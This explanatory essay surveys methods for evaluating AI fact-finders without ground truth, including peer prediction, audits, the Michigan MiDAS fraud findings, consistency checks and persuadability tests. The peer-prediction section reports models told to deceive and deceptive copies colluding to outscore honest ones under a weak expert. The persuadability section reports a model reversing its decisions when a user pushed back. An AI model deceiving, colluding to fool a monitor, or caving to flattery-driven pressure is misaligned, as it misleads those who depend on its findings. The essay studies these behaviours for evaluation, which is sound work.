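Peer prediction uses agreement as an incentive rather than a measurement. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. It pays someone according to how well their report predicts a report by someone else who looked at the same thing.

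Suppose two investigators separately examine each insurance claim, and each reports fraud in 20% of them. When the first investigator sees signs of fraud, the second reports fraud 60% of the time. When the first sees none, the second reports fraud 10% of the time. The insurer scores the first investigator like this:

1. Before reading the first report, it gives the second investigator's report a 20% probability of being "fraud."
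2. It reads the first report and revises that probability to 60% if the report is "fraud," or 10% if it is "genuine."
3. It reads the second report and divides the revised probability of that report by the original one.
4. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the result, which is positive if the first report improved the prediction and negative if it made it worse.

If both investigators report fraud, the first scores log₂(60% / 20%), or about 1.6. If the second reports "genuine" instead, the first scores log₂(40% / 80%), or −1. The table gives the first investigator's expected score if the second is truthful.

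| What the first investigator saw | Reports "fraud" | Reports "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fraud | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| No signs of fraud | −0.74 | 0.05 |

In both rows, the truthful report has the higher expected score, so truth-telling is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to lie. The insurer never has to find out whether a claim was fraudulent.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out two weaknesses in the original method. It works only if what one person sees is related to what the other sees. It also has other equilibria, including some in which the reports contain no information and everyone earns at least as much as they would by telling the truth.

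### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a version of peer prediction to language models. Models usually answer in paragraphs, so the researchers couldn't count how often one short answer followed another. Instead, a separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score depends on how much its answer raised the estimate. Every model takes a turn in each role.

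The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and looked at the correct answers only to check their results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on ratings from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

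They also tested whether the scores could distinguish models told to answer honestly from copies told to deceive. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the models it was scoring, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

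The results for individual questions were much less reliable. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers paired. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. An insurer would have to know which of these subjects its disputes resemble before relying on the scores.

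### Shared mistakes and collusion

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answering is an equilibrium under their scoring rule, and that no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. In the theorem, "honest" means that a model reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true.

The guarantee therefore doesn't protect against shared mistakes. Suppose both investigators believe that a missing receipt proves fraud, and a fifth of claimants have no receipt. They report fraud for the same claims, so each fraud report predicts the other perfectly and scores log₂(100% / 20%), or 2.3. Matching fraud reports received only 1.6 when the investigators judged each claim on its evidence. If one of them found a photograph proving that the woman owned her bracelet, reporting her claim as genuine would bring a heavy penalty, because the other would still report fraud. Two AI systems trained on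 the same insurer's old files could behave the same way.

The first theorem also assumes that all the models and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem relaxes this assumption and shows that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. It is hard to know whether a group of language models meets that condition. Li and colleagues' experiment with 32 judges suggests that the number of models is a poor measure of their diversity.

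The theorems also don't rule out collusion, because they cover only cases where one participant changes its behavior alone. If every investigator secretly agreed to swap the words "fraud" and "genuine," each report would still predict the others equally well. Once the expert had adjusted to the swap, the scores would be the same as before, even though every investigator was lying.

Qiu and colleagues ran some early tests with four copies of the same model, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored higher when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert, with 360 million parameters, still favored honest answers when half the group was deceptive. When three of the four were deceptive, the results depended on how the researchers measured them.

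## Can past verdicts, expert ratings or checkable cases stand in for the truth?

Agreement rates and peer prediction both compare one fallible opinion with another. An insurer might prefer to score its AI system against something closer to the truth. It could use its thousands of old decisions, pay experts to rate the system's reports, or test the system on claims where it knows what happened.

### Past decisions

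Past court decisions take almost no effort to collect. Most research on predicting court cases has treated past outcomes as fixed, objective labels, according to Steging and Zbiegień.

Training adjusts a model to match the recorded answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Suppose the insurer's staff have decided 1,000 jewelry claims without receipts and marked 600 of them as fraudulent, though only 300 were. A model that gives such claims a 60% probability of fraud will fit the files better than one that gives them 30%, the true rate. If the insurer then tests both models on more of its own files, the 60% model will again score better.

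Random errors do less damage because they give a model no pattern to learn. If tired employees mislabel one claim in ten at random, a model trained on their labels can end up more accurate than they are. The insurer wouldn't notice, because a model that was always right would score only 90% against those labels. A model does copy mistakes that follow a pattern, such as distrust of people without receipts. Steging and Zbiegień give the example of bail, where a model trained carelessly on old records learns to repeat past detention decisions instead of predicting who would return to court. An AI arbitrator trained on past awards would have the same problem.

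Their own experiment uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most of the court's cases. A few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, which has the final word and sometimes disagrees. If a case stopped at the Chamber, nobody knows what the Grand Chamber would have decided. The researchers collected 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth and tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. The table shows how each would treat a case in which six of the seven judges found a violation.

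| Method | What the model learns from the 6–1 vote | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's decision | Violation | The Grand Chamber would have agreed |
| Follow any judge who found a violation | Violation | That judge was right |
| Follow any judge who found none | No violation | The dissenter was right |
| Average the votes | 86% violation | An average of votes is meaningful |
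| Use each vote separately | Six examples of a violation and one of none | Every vote is equally valid |
| Keep only unanimous Chamber cases | Nothing | Unanimous judges are right |
| Copy the most similar Grand Chamber case | Whatever the Grand Chamber decided there | Similar descriptions lead to similar decisions |
| Use only Grand Chamber cases | Nothing | The cases that got there are typical |
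| Use only Grand Chamber cases, giving more weight to those that resemble Chamber cases | Nothing | Every case could have got there, and the records show everything that affected its chances |

Nobody can verify any of these assumptions, and the choice among them had large effects. For one case, the models that counted a violation whenever any judge found one gave an average probability of violation of 93%, while the models that kept only unanimous Chamber cases gave 2%. A second case had an equally large gap, and the researchers could find nothing about either case to explain the gaps.

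The scores also suggest that a model learns to predict the decisions of whoever supplied its labels. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 100 is perfect, models trained on the Chamber's decisions scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on later Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19 on later Grand Chamber cases and about 0 on Chamber ones. This is weak evidence, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and the scores varied widely from one training set to another. All the models were also poor predictors, and better ones might have disagreed less. But the cardiac-arrest models that Schoeffer and colleagues built predicted known outcomes very well and still disagreed sharply.

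The models in the human rights experiment read the facts as the court had written them up after its ruling. Similarly, an insurance employee who has decided that the woman made up the bracelet may write "changed her story" in the file, where another would have written "remembered more details." A model that reads the file then gets part of the earlier decision along with the evidence.

### Expert ratings

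If the insurer asks experts to rate its system's reports instead, the results may depend heavily on how it asks. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared two methods on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as analyzing a contract or preparing questions for a client. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote three versions of each piece of work, with instructions to make one excellent, one good and one intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. Practicing lawyers then either scored the three versions against a detailed list of criteria, called a rubric, or compared them in pairs and picked the better one each time. The same lawyers used both methods, but each lawyer used only one per task.

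Rankings based on comparing pairs had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings based on the rubrics had a correlation of only 0.15. Comparing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for scoring.

This is a good reason to ask experts which of two reports is better instead of asking for a score out of 100. But the researchers' instructions had created the order that the lawyers recovered. A model told to take positions and spell out its reasoning writes differently, and a lawyer could notice this without checking whether the analysis is correct. The rubrics took off points for hallucinations and irrelevant material, which the instructions may not have changed much. Another language model preferred the "excellent" version to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100, so the differences in quality may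 have been modest. The rubrics' low correlation could be partly because the better-sounding versions weren't much more accurate.

The researchers don't think court outcomes would be a better standard than lawyers' ratings, because a strong brief can lose when the facts are against the client.

Expert ratings are better for judging whether the evidence supports a finding than whether the finding is true. Two experienced investigators can read the file on the missing bracelet and agree that one report weighs the evidence more carefully than another, without knowing whether the bracelet was in the drawer. Asking them only which report is better can't reveal that both are bad, whereas asking them to score each report can.

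### How far from the average judge?

Some researchers use the experts' average opinion as the benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who chose sentences in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. All the models also came closer to the judges' average than the typical judge did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that a model which does better than judges by this minimal standard is closer to any plausible right answer.

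Suppose five judges would sentence the same man to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average sentence is 6 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always outputs 5 years differs from it by only 1 year.

| If the right sentence is | The judges' average error is | The model's error is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 9 years | 3.4 years | 4 years |
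| 12 years | 6 years | 7 years |

The model is closer to the average than the judges are, but its errors are larger than theirs if the right sentence is 9 or 12 years. The researchers' argument is stronger for a model that gives exactly the average, because its error can never be larger than the judges' average error, whatever the right sentence is. But if the right sentence is 12 years, that model would still be 6 years off, because every judge in the example was too lenient.

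Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common, including some mistakes. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which federal judges on average tended to favor sympathetic defendants, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. With only two cases, a model could also come close to both averages by luck.

The models' consistency has some value even if nobody knows the right sentence, because a defendant's punishment shouldn't depend on which judge is free that day. But a model can be consistently too harsh.

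### The claims that nobody investigated

Insurers learn the truth about some claims, such as when an investigator finds a camera reported stolen for sale in the claimant's online shop, or when the claimant confesses. But most of these claims looked suspicious from the start, so they aren't a typical sample.

Suppose an AI system flags 400 of an insurer's 10,000 claims as possible fraud. Investigators check all 400 and confirm fraud in 300, so the insurer knows that 75% of the flags were right. It pays the other 9,600 claims without investigating them. If 288 of those are fraudulent, the system caught 300 frauds out of 588, a detection rate of 51%. But the insurer's records contain only the 300 frauds that the system caught, so the detection rate calculated from them is 100%.

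These records also make it hard to show that another system is better. A system that flagged the other 288 frauds would appear to have made 288 errors, because the insurer has filed all of those claims as honest. And if the insurer retrains its own system on these records, the system will get better at finding the kind of fraud it already finds.

### Random audits

To estimate how many frauds it misses, the insurer has to investigate a random sample of the unflagged claims. Suppose it checks 400 of the 9,600 and finds that 12, or 3%, are fraudulent. It can then estimate that it missed 3% of 9,600, or 288 frauds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 150 to 500. The 12 frauds show that the detection rate is below 100%, and the interval implies a rate between about 38% and 67%.

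Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many audits. If an investigation costs $500, the first 400 audits cost $200,000 and catch 12 frauds, so they probably don't pay for themselves. About 388 honest claimants, whom nobody suspected, would also have to look for old receipts and answer an investigator's questions.

An insurer can save money by auditing suspicious claims more often than others, as long as it sets and records each claim's chance of being audited. If it audits one in ten claims of a certain type, each audited claim counts as ten in the final estimate. Steging and Zbiegień's last method used similar weights for Grand Chamber cases. An audit avoids two problems with their data: nobody had set the chances in advance, and some cases had no chance of reaching the Grand Chamber.

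States run audits of this kind under the U.S. Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement program, investigating random samples of paid and denied unemployment claims.

Random selection makes the audited claims typical, but some of them still can't be resolved. Suppose the 400 audits find 12 frauds and leave another 40 claims unresolved, like the one about the bracelet. The share of frauds could then be anywhere from 3%, if all 40 people were honest, to 13%, if none were. Auditing more claims wouldn't narrow this range, because about a tenth of the new ones would be unresolved too. Investigators may also look harder at claims they know the system flagged, so the insurer should keep that information from them.

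### Planted claims and exonerations

A tester can avoid unresolved claims by making up the cases. The insurer could ask its employees to write 50 fraudulent claims and 50 honest ones and mix them in with real claims. It could also stage a burglary in an empty house, with a list of what was in every drawer. The testers would know the right answer for each invented claim. They need both kinds because a system that called every claim fraudulent would get a perfect score on a test made up only of frauds.

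Planted frauds contain only the tricks that the people who wrote them thought of. An employee who has an afternoon to invent a burglary may describe the same bracelet differently on two forms, and a system that looks for inconsistencies will catch it, but the system might miss a practiced fraudster who has rehearsed the story. So a system that catches 45 of 50 planted frauds won't necessarily catch 90% of real ones. Planted claims also don't show how common fraud is, because the tester chose how many to plant. For counterfactual questions, a tester could instead build a computer simulation in which the causes are known.

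Exonerations reveal the truth in a few criminal cases. Sometimes a DNA test or another person's confession shows, years after a conviction, that the convicted person was innocent. A tester could give an AI system the evidence from the original trial and see whether it makes the same mistake.

But exonerations are a selected group as well. A DNA test can clear someone only if the culprit left a sample and the police kept it. Lawyers may spend years fighting a life sentence, but few would do that over a fine. Known errors are also overwhelmingly wrongful convictions, because the authorities rarely keep investigating after an acquittal. A system that acquitted everyone would get a perfect score on a test of exonerations, so the tester would have to add cases where later evidence confirmed guilt. A famous exoneration may also appear in a language model's training data, in which case the test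 measures the model's memory.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Officials in Michigan went back over tens of thousands of automated fraud findings, which few agencies have ever done. The state's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect and decide fraud cases in October 2013. People it had accused later sued the companies and officials responsible. The judge explained how the system worked in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*:

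1. MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would seem to have earned $500 a week throughout.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. If they ticked "I needed the money" as the reason, the software found fraud, even if they had denied lying.
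3. It also found fraud if they didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail. MiDAS looked back as far as six years, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped collecting benefits, and nobody checked that their addresses were still right.
4. It then demanded the money back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount and interest of 1% a month.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS could not determine whether there had been one. Someone might have left the questionnaire unanswered because they had lied or because they had moved house.

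One of the plaintiffs, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 after failing to reply to the questionnaire. She said she hadn't known about it. According to the records, someone opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire's arrival and the finding of fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began to review the old ones. The first result, reported in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), was that 93% of the findings were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that figure, which covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases then known. The final figures, in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover findings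 that nobody had appealed.

| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final figures: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final figures: started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final figures: both groups together | 62,784 | about 70% |

A much smaller check could have exposed the problem early. If the agency had examined a random sample of 100 computer-decided findings, the result would very probably have been within about seven percentage points of the eventual 85%.

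### What the reversals mean

A reversal meant only that the agency no longer stood by its finding of fraud, so the 85% isn't the share of accused people who had done nothing wrong. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The examiners also overturned every finding that rested on someone's failure to reply. Some of those people may have been lying. If 20 out of 100 were, the examiners would still have reversed all 100 findings.

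The 85% therefore better measures how many findings the evidence didn't support than how many were false. That is still a terrible result, because the agency had demanded penalties from these people without evidence of intent. Some of the findings that survived may also be false, because the same agency checked them, often with little new information.

Some reversals also reflect a change in the rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the agency's reasons for the reversals it had made by the midpoint of its review of cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, which the U.S. Department of Labor no longer allowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers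 often didn't. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

The gap between the 85% and 44% reversal rates doesn't show how much the investigators helped, either. They may have stopped some bad findings, but the cases they received may also have been stronger to begin with. It is also unclear which findings belong in which group. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan reports an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of the findings potentially came from automatic decisions, but in the final figures, 64% are in the computer-decided group. People used the term "auto-adjudication" inconsistently, and employees who made a finding themselves could follow the same decision rules as the software. The figures do show that sending a case to an investigator was not much of a safeguard, since the agency later reversed 44% of those findings.

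### Findings that nobody reviewed

In December 2016, applying the first review's 93% reversal rate to all 53,633 cases would have given an estimate of about 50,000 wrong findings. But the first review covered cases that the computer decided alone, and the reversal rate was less than half as high where an investigator had been involved. The first batch was unusual even among computer-decided cases. If that whole batch is included in the final group of 40,195, the agency reversed only about three quarters of the other cases in the group.

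Appeals are no better as a sample. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. People with a good defense have more reason to appeal, so the appeal results could make the other findings look worse than they were. But many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal, and some of them would have had a good defense too.

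The rule that produced an unreviewed finding is a better guide to whether it is right than the overall error rate. Since the examiners overturned every finding based on silence, another one based on silence should almost certainly be overturned too. A finding based on an employer's weekly records and the claimant's own admission would be much stronger, and neither 85% nor 70% is much help in judging it. The review provides no information about frauds that MiDAS missed, because it covered only people whom the agency had already accused.

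The number of people compensated is also a poor guide to the number of errors. The state agreed in 2022 to a $20 million settlement that covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), although the agency had reversed about 44,000 findings. The difference is partly because the state's highest court had limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after March 9, 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

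## What can be learned by changing the case and watching the answer?

A tester can catch some mistakes without learning the truth. Suppose an AI system gives an 80% chance that the woman made up the bracelet. In a separate session, the tester asks whether she made up anything on her list of stolen items, and the system gives 70%. The bracelet is on the list, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. At least one answer is wrong, though the tester can't tell which and still doesn't know whether the bracelet existed.

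### Answers that can't both be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A consistency check needs a rule of the following form, where the x's are cases and the y's are their correct answers, which nobody has to know:

if x₁, x₂, … are related in one way, then y₁, y₂, … must be related in another

In the bracelet example, the first event is part of the second, so the first probability can't be higher. The tester looks for sets of related cases where the system's answers break the rule, and one such set proves that the system made a mistake.

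One of their experiments tested bail decisions. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to release each one. They also made ten altered copies of each record, changing either the charge (from a misdemeanor to a felony or the reverse) or the number of earlier crimes, and keeping the suspect's other details the same. A worse record should never turn a refusal of bail into a release, though it might justify the opposite change. The model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. In one case, it would have released a suspect only if the suspect had committed an additional crime.

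This rule depends on a judgment about bail as well as logic. A suspect with more earlier arrests might also have a longer history of turning up for court. The records here contained no such history, so the rule seems safe, but in a more detailed case file it is harder to find a change that could point in only one direction.

The simple records may also have kept the error rate low. Both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did worse on questions about future events. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but on 11% of questions the total was off by more than 20 points. Rewording a question moved its answer by more than 20 points 12.5% of the time. When the researchers told it to consider the opposite question before answering, failures on opposite questions fell to 3%, but failures on reworded questions rose to 17%. Both models are now several generations old,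 so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the result suggests that when developers train a system to pass one check, it may get no better at the others.

The result also depends on which fact the tester changes. In another experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a small model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact seldom changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

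### Sympathy and precedent

A more informative experiment changes one detail that should affect the answer and another that shouldn't. *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, did this with a war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. A court had convicted a military leader of helping an army that attacked civilians. The question on appeal was whether he was guilty even if he had not directed his help specifically toward the crimes.

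Half of the participants received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it. In some files the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in others the defendant showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. This is called a 2 × 2 design because two details with two versions each make four possible files.

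Posner and Saran gave each file to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages follow from the differences between groups that the study reports.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
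| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The precedent had a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Judges upheld 56% of convictions when the defendant was sympathetic and 93% when he wasn't, while the precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so nobody could have discovered its influence by reading them.

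Each of the judges' percentages comes from only a handful of people, and most of the difference between the judges and GPT-4o is in the first row. Although GPT-4o's answers moved in the direction of the precedent, it still upheld the conviction 76% of the time when the precedent supported reversal. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding. But a tester who checked only the direction of the change would miss how small it was.

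The result also depended on the instructions. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar assessing the trial court's ruling, instead of a judge deciding the appeal, the defendant's character did affect its answers.

Most of the other models tested, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, behaved like GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy as well as precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded to both at one randomness setting, but at a lower one it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested. The study's suggested explanation is that GPT-4o, which could read less text at once, received summaries that may have lost the subtle cues about the defendant. This is hard to accept, because the study also says that GPT-4o received the documents containing those cues in full.

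In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) later tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. A woman is badly injured in a car accident while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, while Kansas law would limit her to $250,000. The court must decide which state's law applies. For some participants, the court was in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. For others, it was in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

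OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Sixty-one federal judges chose that answer 52% of the time. Only some older models did slightly worse than the judges. Making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges.

### Is the stricter judge the better one?

The models gave the expected answer 100% of the time and the judges 52%, but the judges' departures from it weren't random. They applied the Kansas limit 31% of the time, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that judges disliked leaving a badly injured woman with compensation for a third of her losses. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down limits of this kind. South Dakota's standard is also loose enough that a judge could choose Nebraska law without clearly violating the standard. Some of the judges'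 "errors" may therefore count as errors only because the designers had decided in advance what the standard required.

The legal realists also held that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons. Posner and Saran take seriously the view that this is often good, because it can prevent absurd results and keep the public's confidence. They point out that GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal much as law students did. If stricter use of precedent made a better judge, they argue, students would be better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than they think, because students could be better at ignoring a defendant's character without being better at the rest of the job.

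There is also much less reason to be flexible when the question is what happened. A judge may have a good reason to soften a harsh rule, but the harshness of the result isn't evidence about the facts. If the woman with the missing bracelet is poor and likable, the insurer might choose to be generous, but it has no more reason to believe the bracelet was in the drawer. Testing whether sympathy changes the answer is therefore fairer to someone finding facts than to someone deciding how to apply the law.

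*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models' judgments of whether someone had been negligent depended much more on what other people usually do than on the costs involved. Ordinary people judged the same way, although legal textbooks emphasize weighing costs against benefits. Whether that is a flaw depends on whose idea of reasonable care the law ought to use.

### When the better advocate wins

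A fact-finder can fail by ignoring what the parties argue or by always agreeing with the more skillful advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured where AI judges fall between these extremes by testing their persuadability, which is how far a decision depends on which advocate argued a side when the merits stay the same.

They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each had disagreed, so there was no uncontroversial right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both sides: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different models. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. Each advocate therefore argued the better side about as often as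 the worse one and should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The measure is how far the results depart from that:

persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| / (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25, which is also the difference between the advocate's 75% win rate and 50%.

Across 20 versions of AI judges, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

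Some of this could be good judging, because a better advocate may notice a point that the other missed. To test this, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers made in the real case. If the weaker advocates were weaker mainly because they missed points, the summary should have helped them catch up, but it made only a small difference. The researchers also asked two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges were apparently responding to something that the graduates didn't consider important.

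In *Judge Dread?* (2026), Suttle worries that persuadable AI judges would favor whoever could afford the best advocate. He admits that nobody knows whether human judges are harder to persuade, since finding out would require experiments on judges.

A low persuadability score isn't necessarily good. The researchers also ran two other tests on the same AI judges. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, each judge first decided without seeing any arguments, and the researchers then gave it only an argument for the opposite result.

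| AI judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most unequal pairing | Decisions that changed when the order changed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |

Reversing the order changed 58% of GPT-5-nano's decisions, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin each time, even though it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher persuadability score but was much harder to sway with a one-sided argument, which suggests it was relying on its own analysis.

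The share of decisions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed rose from 11% to 55% when the conversation included its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument against it. An insurance employee who disputes the system's answer might therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion.

The order test also sets a minimum error rate, as disagreements between judges and juries did. GPT-5.1 gave contradictory decisions in the two orders in 17% of trials, so if each case has a right answer, at least 8.5% of all its decisions were wrong. For GPT-5-nano, the minimum is 29%. The tests don't set a maximum, because a model could also be wrong in both orders.

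### Simulated jurors and shuffled evidence

Studies of simulated jurors make similar changes to criminal cases. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault allegations, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 as jurors. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64% and people put it at 59%. But the models voted to convict only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people, so their threshold for convicting was evidently higher. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had come forward sooner, while the length of the delay had hardly affected people's judgments.

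Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 invented cases. Wu kept the evidence in each case the same and varied the defendant's background, the juror's background and politics, and whether the defendant made a statement. Adding a statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. On average, it made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient and Claude Opus 4.6 harsher.

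Simulated jurors were also more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds suited their politics, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones. But Wu had instructed the models to play jurors with those politics, so the results may partly measure how well a model plays a role. They don't show that the same model would favor anyone without an assigned role.

Even the order of the evidence can change the answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small model checked 100 public claims against passages of evidence. Shuffling the passages changed whether its verdict was right on ten claims, six in one direction and four in the other. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, the total score moved by only two claims, and someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the instability.

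### Taking the evidence out of the file

The philosophers' idea of sensitivity, that a finding should depend on whether it is true, suggests another test. A tester can't go back and make the woman honest or dishonest, but the tester can change her file to resemble the one that would probably exist if the facts had been different. For an insurer's fraud system, the test could work like this:

1. Separate the profile, such as her postcode, age and earlier claims, from the evidence about this burglary.
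2. Run the original file several times, then run it with the pages in a different order, to see how much the answer varies for no good reason.
3. Remove the important evidence and leave the profile alone.
4. Replace that evidence with evidence pointing the other way.
5. Restore the original evidence and change the profile.

In this invented file, the evidence against her is that she described the bracelet differently on three occasions. Three systems each estimate an 80% probability of fraud from the original file.

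| Version of the file | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same pages in a different order | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Her descriptions removed | 78% | 40% | 50% |
| Descriptions match, and a photograph shows her wearing the bracelet | 76% | 8% | 35% |
| Original evidence, different postcode and no earlier claims | 25% | 70% | 60% |

System A is effectively scoring her profile. It would have accused her whatever she said about the bracelet, even if it wrote her a letter about her changing descriptions. System B depends mainly on the evidence. System C seems to respond to the evidence too, since its answer drops 30 points when the tester removes her descriptions. But shuffling the pages moves its answer by 35 points, so the tester can't conclude much from that drop.

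The tester has to remove every trace of the evidence. If an employee wrote "changed her story" in the notes, deleting only the woman's statements would leave the accusation in place. A gap in the file might also look suspicious, so the tester should make the shorter file read like an ordinary one from early in a claim.

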